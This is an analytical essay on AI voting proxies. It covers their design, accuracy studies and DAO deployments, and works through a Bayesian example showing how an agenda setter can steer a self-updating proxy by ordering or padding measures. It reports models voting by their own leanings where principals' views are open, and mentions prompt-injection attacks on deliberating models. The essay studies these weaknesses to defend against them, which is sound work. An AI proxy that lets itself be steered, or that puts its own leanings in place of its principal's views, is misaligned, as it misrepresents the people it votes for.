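# How the order of votes can steer what an AI voting proxy infers from its own earlier votes

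## What an AI voting proxy infers, and where its own votes enter

An AI voting proxy is a software system that casts votes in the name of a person, called the *principal*. Shareholders have long appointed human proxies to vote for them at company meetings. An AI proxy works the same way, with the principal keeping the right to vote and the proxy exercising it.

When the principal says how to vote on a measure, the proxy doesn't need to infer anything. But people want a proxy mostly for the measures they have no time to study. Small investors who own shares through funds face hundreds of shareholder proposals a year (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, 2025). *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and politics, describes a possible future in which public ballots also have hundreds of items. Nobody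 states a view on every measure, so the proxy has to infer some of its principal's views from others.

Suppose a resident has told her proxy that she wants more buses and lower property taxes. A measure comes up that would pay for buses out of property tax. Her statements conflict here, so the proxy guesses and votes yes. A month later, the city proposes a tram line, also paid for out of property tax. If the proxy counts the bus vote as something she did, it will treat that vote as evidence that she puts transport above taxes, even though she never said so and the vote was the proxy's own guess.

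If another measure had come first, the proxy's first guess might have gone the other way, and so might its vote on the tram. The *agenda setter* is whoever decides which measures come up and when, such as a city council, a company's board, or the members of an online organisation who put proposals forward.

### How a proxy arrives at a vote

Fulay, Demir and colleagues write the proxy's task as a function of *x*, the information the system holds about a shareholder's preferences, and *p*, a proposal. The function returns the probability that the shareholder would vote yes. In their design, shareholders supply *x* by answering questions at the start and again from time to time. Designs differ mainly in where they keep *x*.

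Fine-tuning stores what the proxy learns about people's choices in the model itself. An engineer trains an existing language model a little further on examples of real choices until its predictions fit them. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, did this with the choices of a group of Brazilian volunteers, retraining about 12% of each model's parameters. An engineer could also fine-tune a model on one person's choices. Fulay, Demir and colleagues expect that to raise accuracy, but warn that a model trained only on, say, environmental proposals might do badly on other topics.

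A preference learner is a smaller statistical model. It gives each feature of a measure a weight, such as how much this person minds a new tax. It predicts a vote from the weighted features and adjusts the weights after each choice it observes.

The simplest design leaves the language model alone and describes the person in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The same model then serves everybody, and only the profile differs. Such a system may also have a memory, a running log of past conversations and actions that it adds to the prompt. Memory has side effects. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of language models as voting advisers, warns that people will ask for advice from an account they already use, so that earlier conversations will bias the answer. (This is a caution about real use; the experiment itself did not include such conversations.)

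The proxy's own votes enter a fine-tuned model if someone adds them to the training examples, and a preference learner if its update step runs after every vote, whether the principal or the proxy chose it. They enter a memory by default, because a log of what the system has done includes its votes unless someone removes them. A *self-updating proxy* is one that revises its picture of the principal after its own votes, as if the principal had cast them.

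In the shareholder design, a fund may use the probability directly, so that a 55% chance of yes counts as 0.55 of that shareholder's weight, or it may round to a plain yes. Rounding does little harm to the current vote. But if the system then adds the rounded vote to *x*, it records a guess hardly better than a coin toss as a firm choice. Fulay, Demir and colleagues do not propose adding rounded votes to *x*, but a system designed without care about what it stores would do so.

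A proxy can act as a delegate, voting as the person would vote, or as a trustee, voting for what it judges to be in the person's interest. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) borrow this old distinction from political theory in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They tested four models in both roles on a hundred fictional voter biographies written by a language model. On contested policies, Claude Sonnet's votes as a delegate matched its default answer (the one it gives when no voter is described) for 57% of voters. When it acted as a trustee and weighted long-term interests heavily, the match rose to 72%. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% in the same comparison.

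These figures show how readily a model relies on its own leanings where a person's stated views leave a question open, but they don't measure accuracy, because the voters were not real. This matters for a record of votes because if a leaning decides one vote, the model can later treat it as a fact about the principal. The problem is most serious for a delegate, whose only job is to match the principal's views.

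### How often the guesses are right

The Brazilian study gives the most concrete numbers. During the 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of policy proposals from the candidates' programmes, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising more state companies, and asked which they preferred. The data cover 267 participants, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices. Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the choices of half the participants, describing each person by traits such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, then had the models predict the other half's choices.

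LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, got 76.7% of the choices right. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 70.4%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B each got a little over 69%. BERT, an older and much smaller model, got 50.8%, about what guessing would achieve. Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, republishes the study and gives the accuracy as around 70–77%.

Gudiño and colleagues compared the language models with a simple "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants choosing a proposal of Lula's, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule makes no prediction, but the models were still right between 65% and 77%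 of the time.

But the models in this test predicted people's choices from demographic traits, without seeing any of their earlier choices. A voting proxy with a year of its principal's statements would have more to go on. There is a hint of this in the thesis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo improved estimates of the whole group's preferences more when it also had a sample of each participant's own choices. That result concerns the group, however, not how often the model was right about one person. Work by Small and colleagues from 2023 is closer to a proxy's task. Fulay, Demir and colleagues cite it as showing that language models predict votes on new statements well from a person's previous votes.

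The models are also old, all from 2024 or earlier. Gudiño and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Claude 3 because nobody outside the companies could yet fine-tune them. Every language model in the study predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates better than everyone else. Current models may well predict better, but it is less clear whether they would close these gaps. Some of the tested models also changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places, and the worst of them gave the same answer in fewer than 70% of cases. (This concerns the order of options within one question, not the order in which measures come up.) Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for full deployment in such systems.

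*Hi Gemini* found something similar for whole parties. Given a voter's issue preferences and priorities, an off-the-shelf model was reasonably good at picking a matching German party. But it recommended the right-wing AfD much more often than an expert model did, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or the BSW.

If the Brazilian rates held for yes-or-no measures, which the study did not test, a proxy that voted on a hundred measures without instructions would cast between 23 and 30 votes that its principal would have cast the other way. Those votes look no different from the correct ones, so a self-updating proxy would learn from all hundred.

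### Where such proxies exist

AI voting proxies for public elections exist only as proposals. AI Frontiers describes AI advice on how to vote as a near-term prospect, and a proxy that casts the vote itself as far more speculative. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviewed projects that use language models in democratic decisions and found that representing individual voters was one of four main uses. It concluded that language models should be kept well away from formal decision-making.

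Shareholder voting looks like an easier place to use AI proxies, since so many owners do not vote at all. According to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026), holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs's shares skipped a 2025 vote on $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives. Giving people a menu of voting policies has not helped much. When the fund company Vanguard tried it, 2% of eligible investors signed up. Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose AI representatives as the remedy, but they list pilots with asset managers as future work.

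AI entered corporate voting in 2026 on the managers' side, in uses that don't involve guessing what an individual saver wants. JPMorgan's asset-management arm is replacing outside voting advisers with an internal platform, Proxy IQ. The platform analyses more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers (EIN Presswire, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, citing the Wall Street Journal). In January an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that investment advisers may use AI to help with such votes but should not let it replace human judgment (NDTV Profit, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes*).

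The working examples come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote on proposals with digital tokens and let software carry out the result. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) notes that turnout is often well below 10% of eligible members. In Arbitrum DAO, a group called Event Horizon says that it already runs personal voting agents. According to its post *Agentic Governance Initiative*, each user creates an agent, which receives a small share of a common pool of voting power and votes in line with the user's general preferences. The user can change those preferences, ask for reasons, or override a vote. Event Horizon explains in *The mission* that it turned to agents because members lacked the time and energy to follow the DAO's business.

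Some delegates in Arbitrum disliked the change. Event Horizon's voting power came from the DAO, which had delegated 7 million of its ARB tokens to draw more people into voting. Areta, a delegate, backed cutting the delegation to 100,000 tokens, arguing that AI agents departed from that purpose. Curia, another delegate, voted to cut it to zero.

Other DAO projects are less like the proxies discussed here. The AI delegates in Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* have cast real votes in another organisation, ENS DAO, but they follow written "bias prompts" and the organisation's constitution, so they have no principal whose views they must infer. ORA has proposed a personal agent for every token holder, which the holder would set up with a prompt and data. Capponi and colleagues ran a simulated voter, which did not represent any particular person, on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs and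 compared its choices with the members' votes.

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an agenda setter steered an AI proxy through the order of votes. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few such proxies exist and a steered vote would look like any other plausible guess. Researchers have studied related kinds of manipulation. Capponi and colleagues cite studies that find agenda control among human voters in DAOs, and Gudiño-Rosero devotes a chapter to attackers who slip instructions into the text that a language model reads during a deliberation. Steering a proxy through the order of votes would require only some control over the schedule, with no planted text. For now, this kind of steering is a prediction based on how these systems work.

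### What the record holds

AI Frontiers suggests that a proxy need not consult its principal when the answer is clear from "your voting history and past interactions with the AI". This seems less sensible once the proxy starts voting, because the "voting history" then mixes the principal's votes with the proxy's own.

Some of it consists of *own statements*, meaning anything the principal said and any vote the principal cast in person. They include an instruction on a particular measure, even though the proxy then casts the vote. The principal did say or do these things, but they are still imperfect evidence. Gudiño-Rosero remarks that lawmakers' recorded votes can reflect party discipline and the selection of what comes to a vote, and the same could hold for anyone.

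A *proxy-cast vote* is one the proxy chose and cast without an instruction on that measure. The bus vote was one, and it shows what the proxy had inferred about the resident at the time.

The principal's reactions to proxy-cast votes are another source of evidence. Fulay, Demir and colleagues want shareholders to receive a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and to be able to correct what the system has inferred about them. If the resident writes back that the bus vote was right or wrong, her reply counts as an own statement. Most of the time she will probably write nothing. Her silence may mean that she agrees, that she does not care, or that she never opened the message, and much of the disagreement over what a proxy may learn from its record is about how to interpret such silence.

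Three rules treat the proxy's earlier votes differently. Under the *statements-only rule*, the proxy infers the principal's views only from her own statements, so it does not use the bus vote as evidence of the resident's views. The *uncorrected-votes rule* also counts proxy-cast votes that the principal could have corrected but did not, so the bus vote counts if the resident had the chance to object and didn't. The *priority-to-the-past rule*, whose name comes from the philosopher Christian List, makes earlier decisions bind later ones whenever they conflict, so the proxy could not go against the bus vote when voting on the tram, even if the resident had never heard of either vote.

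## How the order of measures changes the proxy's later votes

Suppose a city will vote on three surveillance measures. M1 would put cameras in railway stations, M2 would add software there to match passengers' faces, and M3 would extend face matching to the whole city. The principal has told her proxy a few things about policing and privacy but has given it no instructions on any of the three measures.

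To keep the arithmetic short, assume that she is either type A, who tolerates surveillance, or type B, who opposes it. Based on her own statements, the proxy assigns a probability of 0.4 to her being type A. The table shows how likely each type is to vote yes on each measure (the numbers are invented).

| Measure | Chance of a yes from type A | Chance of a yes from type B | Proxy's prediction when P(A) = 0.4 |
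|---|---|---|---|
| M1, station cameras | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| M2, face matching at stations | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| M3, city-wide face matching | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

The last column is the average of the two types' values, weighted by each type's probability. For M1, this is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The proxy votes yes when its prediction is above 0.5. If it learns nothing from its own votes, it votes yes on M1 and no on M2 and M3, whatever their order.

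### What a self-updating proxy does with its own vote

A self-updating proxy revises P(A) after each vote with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Write *b* for the current value of P(A), and *p* and *q* for the chances that types A and B would vote yes on the measure. After a yes vote,

new *b* = *b* × *p* / (*b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × *q*)

After a no vote, the same formula applies with 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* in place of *p* and *q*. The formula is the right way to learn from a vote that the principal cast in person, but a vote that the proxy chose only follows from the proxy's existing estimates.

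If the city takes the measures in the order M1, M2, M3, the steps are these:

- M1: the prediction is 0.66, so the proxy votes yes. P(A) becomes 0.36 / 0.66 = 0.55.
- M2: the prediction is now 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53, so the proxy votes yes. P(A) becomes 0.436 / 0.527 = 0.83.
- M3: the prediction is 0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.60, so the proxy votes yes. P(A) becomes 0.579 / 0.597 = 0.97.

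The proxy has approved all three measures and is now almost certain that its principal tolerates surveillance. She has said nothing since the start. If the city takes the same measures in reverse, the result is very different:

- M3: the prediction is 0.34, so the proxy votes no. P(A) becomes 0.12 / 0.66 = 0.18.
- M2: the prediction is 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.31, so the proxy votes no. P(A) becomes 0.036 / 0.691 = 0.05.
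- M1: the prediction is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52, so the proxy votes yes. P(A) becomes 0.047 / 0.521 = 0.09.

Three measures can come in six orders. For each order, the next table gives the proxy's vote on each measure and, in brackets, its prediction when it voted.

| Order | Vote on M1 | Vote on M2 | Vote on M3 | Final P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, M3 | yes (0.66) | yes (0.53) | yes (0.60) | 0.97 |
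| M1, M3, M2 | yes (0.66) | no (0.37) | no (0.43) | 0.09 |
| M2, M1, M3 | yes (0.56) | no (0.44) | no (0.24) | 0.09 |
| M2, M3, M1 | yes (0.52) | no (0.44) | no (0.19) | 0.09 |
| M3, M1, M2 | yes (0.57) | no (0.37) | no (0.34) | 0.09 |
| M3, M2, M1 | yes (0.52) | no (0.31) | no (0.34) | 0.09 |

The proxy votes yes on all three measures only when they come in the order M1, M2, M3. In the other five orders, it votes the same way as a proxy that never updates on its own votes, but it ends up with a much lower P(A) than the principal's statements support.

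Odds make the reason easier to see. The odds of type A against type B start at 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. A yes on M1 multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, a yes on M2 by 4, and a yes on M3 by 7. The proxy votes yes on M2 only when the odds are above 1, and on M3 only when they are above 2. It votes yes on M1 at any odds, because even type B has a 0.5 chance of accepting station cameras. The yes on M1 was therefore certain from the start, but it still raises the odds to 1.2, above the 1 needed for M2. The yes on M2 then raises them to 4.8, above the 2 needed for M3.

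The five other orders all end at 0.09 because the proxy casts the same votes in each, and multiplication gives the same product in any order. Testing the update formula on a fixed set of votes in different orders would therefore reveal no problem. The order matters because it changes which votes the proxy casts, and the formula then treats each of those votes as a fact about the principal.

### What the steering costs the principal

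If we take the principal's own statements as the best available evidence, P(A) really is 0.4. A proxy that votes yes, no, no then has probabilities of 0.66, 0.56 and 0.66 of agreeing with her on the three measures, an average of 0.63. A proxy that votes yes on everything has probabilities of 0.66, 0.44 and 0.34, an average of 0.48, which is slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from voting at random.

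Only a type B principal loses. Three yes votes match a type A principal's views 80% of the time, compared with 47% for yes, no, no. For a type B principal, the match drops from 73% to 27%. The agenda setter has in effect made the proxy vote as if the principal were type A, when the principal's own statements made type B more likely.

The problem would not be visible in the proxy's internal figures. Its predictions when it cast the three votes were 0.66, 0.53 and 0.60, which imply that it will agree with her 59% of the time, and its confidence in its picture of her is higher at the end than at the start.

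In the order M1, M2, M3, any starting P(A) above about 0.36, including the example's 0.4, produces three yes votes. Below that, no order of these three measures changes any vote. Opponents of surveillance can also use the order for some starting values of P(A). At P(A) = 0.6, a proxy that never updates on its own votes votes yes on M1 and M2 and no on M3. If M3 comes first and M2 second, a self-updating proxy votes no on M3, which lowers its P(A) to 0.33, so it votes no on M2 as well.

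### Drawing the vote at random

So far the proxy has always cast the more likely vote. It could instead vote at random in proportion to its prediction, so that a prediction of 0.66 gives a yes 66% of the time. This considerably changes the effect of self-updating.

On M1, the proxy draws a yes with probability 0.66, which raises P(A) to 0.545, or a no with probability 0.34, which lowers P(A) to 0.118. The weighted average is 0.66 × 0.545 + 0.34 × 0.118 = 0.40, the same as P(A) before the vote. This holds for any measure and any starting belief *b*. The predicted chance of each vote is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it cancels and leaves *b* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*) = *b*, where *p* is the chance of a yes under A.

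Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. A single proxy's belief still moves. In about 21% of runs, the sampling proxy draws three yes votes and ends at 0.97, as the steered proxy did. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) build a statistical method on this kind of movement in *Martingale posterior distributions*. They draw an imaginary observation from a model's predictions, update on it, and repeat until the estimate settles. By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, each run settles on a random value, and the values from many runs have the same distribution as the original belief. If the surveillance proxy kept voting on measures like M2, it would become practically certain of type A in 40% of runs and of type B in the other 60%.

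Fong and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty by the spread across many runs. A self-updating proxy that samples its votes completes only one such run and treats the result as knowledge about its principal.

Sampling removes the agenda setter's advantage, at least on average. Since the expected belief stays at 0.4, the chance of a yes on M3 is 0.34 whether M3 comes first, second or last. Watching the votes and waiting for a good moment to propose M3 doesn't help either, as long as the setter must propose it exactly once. But sampling makes the proxy less accurate. Across the three measures, a sampled vote matches the principal's about 54% of the time, compared with 63% for a proxy that casts the more likely vote and ignores its own record.

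The difference between the two kinds of proxy grows when many people use them. If 1,000 principals had all made statements that give P(A) = 0.4, and these estimates are right, about 340 of them would vote yes on city-wide face matching. Sampling proxies would cast about 340 yes votes in any order of measures. Proxies that take the likelier vote and ignore their own record would cast none. Proxies that take the likelier vote but update on their own earlier votes would all vote yes if they faced M1, M2, M3 in that order. All 1,000 would make the same mistake at the same step, so their errors would not cancel out. Real principals would differ in what they had said, so their proxies' votes would vary more. A fund that counted each prediction as a fraction of a vote, as the shareholder design allows, would also reach about 340 yes votes.

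### The Pólya urn

Probability theorists have studied processes of this kind for about a century, mostly with a simple model called the Pólya urn. Pemantle (2007) describes it in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls settles on a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Pemantle notes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this behaviour under different names; economists call it lock-in.

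Suppose red stands for yes and black for no, and a proxy keeps only a count of its votes on one kind of measure. The two balls at the start mean that the proxy starts with no information about which way the principal leans. If it draws its vote according to the share of red balls and then records the vote as hers, it is a Pólya urn. It will end up with a firm estimate of how often she votes yes, and the first few random draws will have influenced that estimate most. Pemantle also proves that the probability of a series of draws depends only on how many are red and how many are black, not on their order. Similarly, for the sampling proxy in the surveillance example, each possible set of votes on M1, M2 and M3 has the same probability in all six orders of the measures.

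A more general urn covers the proxy that takes the likelier vote. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews urns in which the chance of adding a red ball can be any function of the present share. If *x* is the share of red balls, *n* the number of balls and π(*x*) the chance that the next ball is red, then

expected change in *x* = (π(*x*) − *x*) / (*n* + 1)

In the Pólya urn, π(*x*) equals *x*, so the expected change in the share is zero. If a proxy always takes the more likely vote, π(*x*) is 1 when *x* is above one half and 0 when it is below, so the present share determines which way the share will move. With three red balls and two black ones, the share of red rises from 0.60 to 0.67 at the next vote, then to 0.71, and reaches 0.92 after twenty votes. With two red and three black, it falls in the same way.

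Most language models fall between the two cases. A setting called temperature determines how strongly a model favours its likelier answers. At 1 it draws from its probabilities as they stand, and close to 0 it nearly always gives the likeliest answer. For a yes-or-no vote, a temperature of *T* turns a probability *x* into *x*^(1/*T*) / (*x*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *x*)^(1/*T*)). Franchini discusses this formula as a model of how wealth concentrates, without reference to language models. When the exponent 1/*T* is 1, the result is the Pólya urn. When it is above 1 (a temperature below 1), the share of each colour moves away from one half and towards 0 or 1. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) shows that, for exponents above 1, only one colour comes up from some point on. Applied to a proxy that counts its own votes, this would mean that at any temperature below 1 it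 eventually votes the same way on every measure of that kind, though this could take very long at temperatures near 1.

These results assume that the model's predictions follow the count exactly. Real models follow it less closely. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer one question repeatedly, and its average prediction shifted during roughly the first five answers before levelling off.

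In the urn, every ball of a colour counts the same, so there is no order to choose, and chance decides the early draws that shape the later ones. In the surveillance example, measures differ in how likely the proxy is to accept them and in how far a yes vote moves its belief, so whoever picks the first measure can steer the later votes.

Something similar has already happened in predictive policing, where software decides which neighbourhoods to patrol and then learns from the crimes that the patrols record. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove in a mathematical model why such software can keep sending police back to the same places regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes that residents report only weakens this feedback loop, but a change to the inputs removes it and lets the software learn the true rates. The case for changing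 the inputs is stronger for a voting proxy, because its votes contain no observation of the principal, whereas police do observe real crimes, though in a skewed selection of places.

### How this differs from classical agenda setting

The order of votes can change a result even when no AI is involved. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, trace the point to a letter Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105. In the cases they and others study, the voters' preferences don't change during the voting.

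Conitzer, Lang and Xia give an example in *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?* Thirty residents vote on whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Ten want only one facility, preferably the pool. Another ten want only one, preferably the court. The last ten want both, but would choose the pool if they could have only one. If the pool comes up first, the first and last groups vote for it, and then the twenty who want only one facility vote down the court. If the court comes up first, the town gets a court and no pool. This assumes that people vote optimistically on the first question, as experiments suggest they do. The residents' preferences are the same in both cases, but their votes on the second facility depend on whether the first was approved, and the order determines which result they know when they vote.

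The order of votes can also matter when a parliament chooses one option from several. Barberà and Gerber analyse two common procedures, assuming that members vote strategically by looking ahead to where each vote will lead. In the amendment procedure, members vote between the first two options, then between the winner and the third, and so on. In the successive procedure, they vote on one option at a time and stop when they adopt one. Barberà and Gerber find that the order doesn't change the result under either procedure if there is a Condorcet winner, an option that would beat every other in a straight majority vote. Otherwise, whoever sets the order can choose among at least as many results under the successive procedure as under the amendment procedure, and sometimes more.

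*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. In its example, there are three voters and four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The law starts at *z*, and the setter wants *w*. Majorities prefer *y* to *z*, *x* to *y*, and *w* to *x*, so the setter proposes *y*, *x* and *w* in turn and each one passes. Yet all three voters prefer the original policy, *z*, to *w*. Earlier work had shown that this strategy works on voters who do not look ahead. Voters who do look ahead can stop a setter who must fix the whole agenda beforehand, and in the example such a setter gets no further than *x*. The paper shows that a setter who can adapt gets *w* even from voters who look ahead. More generally, given enough rounds, such a setter gets their favourite policy whenever every other policy has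 an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it.

Classical agenda control requires either linked preferences, as with the pool and the court, or a conflict between voters that leaves no option able to beat all the others, but a self-updating proxy can be steered without either. The surveillance example has only one principal, and given her type, her view on M3 does not depend on what happened to M1 or M2. If she voted in person, the order would make no difference. It matters only because the proxy is unsure of her type and treats its own guesses as new evidence about it.

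This also limits how much experience with human voters can reassure us about proxies. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, found that a computer can quickly work out whether some agenda would make a chosen option win, but that such an agenda very rarely exists in real-world preference data. It was rare because it requires a suitable pattern of preferences across many voters, whereas a proxy can be steered even when its principal is the only voter.

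### What the agenda setter must know and control

To steer the surveillance proxy, the agenda setter has to know that it learns from its own votes, roughly how it connects one measure with another, and roughly where its belief starts. Any starting belief above 0.36 will do, so the setter doesn't need the exact value. Someone who could run the same software on made-up profiles might find a workable order by trial and error.

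Conitzer and colleagues assume more than this in their model, where the chair of the meeting knows how every voter would vote in every situation. They show that even with this knowledge, finding a winning order is NP-complete in most cases, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as the number of issues grows. The result holds even with one voter, but it doesn't establish that a single proxy is protected, because the proof for one voter allows for inconsistent behaviour, such as supporting the pool if the court has either passed or failed but opposing it while the court is undecided. A proxy that follows Bayes' rule cannot behave like that, because its belief before a vote always lies between what it would believe after a yes and after a no. A setter who wants M3 to pass also doesn't need to search through every order, because it is enough to begin with measures that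 the proxy will accept anyway.

A setter who can also add measures needs to know even less. Suppose the principal's statements make her very probably an opponent of surveillance, with P(A) = 0.1. None of the six orders would get the proxy to approve face matching. But the proxy votes yes on any measure like M1, whatever its current belief, and each yes multiplies the odds of A by 1.8. After four such measures, such as cameras in four different stations, the proxy would vote yes on face matching at stations. After five, it would vote yes on city-wide face matching straight away. The setter in the model of Ali and colleagues has to adapt to the votes as they come in, but this setter only has to put enough mild measures first. The calculation assumes that the proxy counts each set of cameras as separate evidence. A better model would treat five nearly identical votes as little more evidence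 than one, so its belief would change much less.

The agenda setter must also control the order of votes for the whole sequence. If a rival gets M2 onto the ballot before M1, or M3 before M2, the plan fails. The setter also relies on the principal not stepping in between votes. If she tells the proxy after the vote on M1 to vote no on M2, the proxy counts this as evidence of her views, its P(A) drops from 0.55 to 0.23, and it votes no on M3.

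### When the order has no effect

The order cannot matter if the measures are unrelated in the proxy's model. If types A and B are equally likely to support longer library hours, a vote on library hours multiplies the odds by 1 and doesn't change any later prediction.

The order of measures can also change how people vote in person, but under a different condition. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (2023) defines a person's preferences as separable if the preferred choice on each issue stays the same whatever happens on the others. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) notes that people with separable preferences vote the same way in any order, and that preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues. Order can still affect a self-updating proxy's votes when its user's preferences are separable, because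 the proxy uses one measure to predict her view of another. The order would be harmless only if the proxy treated the measures as unrelated, and a proxy that treated all measures as unrelated could not infer anything from what she had told it about other issues.

Simultaneous votes also remove the effect. If M1, M2 and M3 appear on one ballot, the proxy can predict all three from the principal's own statements and vote yes, no, no. Conitzer and colleagues point out that voting in parallel also removes the chair's influence over their thirty residents, but both the pool and the court would then pass, which is the worst outcome for twenty of them. This problem arises from linked preferences, so a principal with separable views would not have it. Preferences on the bus and tram measures from the previous section might be linked, since someone willing to pay for one out of property tax may not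 want to pay for both.

The measures on a single ballot are simultaneous for the proxy only if its software treats them that way. A program that works down the page and updates after each measure handles them in sequence. So does a language model that writes its answers one after another, because it predicts each answer from text that includes the earlier ones. In either case, whoever orders the measures on the ballot has the same influence as someone who schedules separate votes.

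## The view that only the principal's own statements count

A proxy that follows the statements-only rule still logs the votes it casts for its principal, because she may want to check them. It doesn't use the log to estimate what she wants.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A proxy computes its vote from the data it holds about the principal (call this *D*), the text of the measure and perhaps a random draw. Once *D* is fixed, none of these inputs depends on what she really thinks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is type A after the proxy has voted is

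P(A | *D*, vote) = P(A | *D*) × P(vote | A, *D*) / P(vote | *D*)

The proxy would cast the same vote, or draw it with the same odds, whichever type the principal is. So P(vote | A, *D*) equals P(vote | *D*), the two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and P(A | *D*, vote) = P(A | *D*).

In the surveillance example, the self-updating proxy multiplied the odds of type A by 1.8 after it voted yes to station cameras. A type A principal is 1.8 times as likely to vote yes as the other type. But the proxy itself was certain to vote yes whichever type the principal was, so the right multiplier is 1. Using 1.8 counts the principal's statements twice, once when the proxy bases its vote on them and again when it treats that vote as evidence about her.

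The equation assumes that the proxy still has *D*. Suppose a fund changes its software supplier and hands over only the log of past votes. The new proxy can learn something from the log, because the old predictions were based on real statements and each vote shows whether a prediction was above or below one half. But a hundred of those votes may be based on the same two sentences from the principal, so the new proxy should treat them together as imprecise evidence of what those two sentences said.

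A more serious objection is that Bayes' rule describes a reasoner who immediately sees everything the data imply, and no real system does. A language model that reads two hundred of the principal's messages may reach a different conclusion if it reads them again. A vote it cast after a careful reading therefore gives some information about what the messages imply, even if it adds nothing new about the principal. This is a reason to save the analysis, or to read the messages several times and average the results. But it isn't much of a reason to treat the vote as the principal's own, because fresh readings reduce the same random error and don't depend on which measure came first.

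Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, apply a related standard to language models. They imagine a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients and a model that generates the other 50 results. The generated results should leave the model's predictions unchanged on average, because all its information about the drug was already in the first 50. They call a shift in these predictions an "introspective hallucination", and found such shifts in some settings with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models.

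This standard is too weak for a voting proxy, because a self-updating proxy that draws its votes at random meets it and can still become almost certain of the wrong type. The equation above requires that the belief not change at all.

### Treating the proxy's votes as interventions

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion from a different starting point. It studies models that learn to predict an expert's actions and then act in the expert's place. Nothing in this part of the literature is about voting, so applying it to proxies is an extension.

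Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that is trained on records of the expert, without seeing what the expert knew, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. This is a correct prediction about the expert. But when the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half, because it treats its own choice as if someone who knew the answer had made it.

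Ortega and colleagues fix this with the *do-operator*, a notation from the study of causation. Writing do(*a*) means that someone set the value *a* from outside, so that it doesn't reflect the causes that normally produce it. With a voting proxy's terms in place of theirs, the two ways to update are

P(type | vote, reply) ∝ P(type) × P(vote | type) × P(reply | type, vote)

P(type | do(vote), reply) ∝ P(type) × P(reply | type, vote)

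Here "reply" is anything the principal says after the vote, and ∝ means "proportional to". The first line is correct if she cast the vote, and the second is correct if the proxy did. The two lines differ only in the factor P(vote | type), which is the multiplier of 1.8 in the surveillance example.

If the proxy's model described both the principal and the proxy, ordinary conditioning would give the right answer, as in the double-counting argument. But a model that learns from people's votes describes only people. It has no way to represent a vote that a machine chose, so someone has to mark that vote as different.

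In the second line, the proxy can still learn from what its vote leads to. If the principal writes back that the vote was wrong, that reply counts in full. The proxy can also use facts about the world. Once the bus levy has passed, the resident pays more tax, and the proxy should take this into account when it votes on the tram. But it may not infer her views on transport from its own yes vote on the buses.

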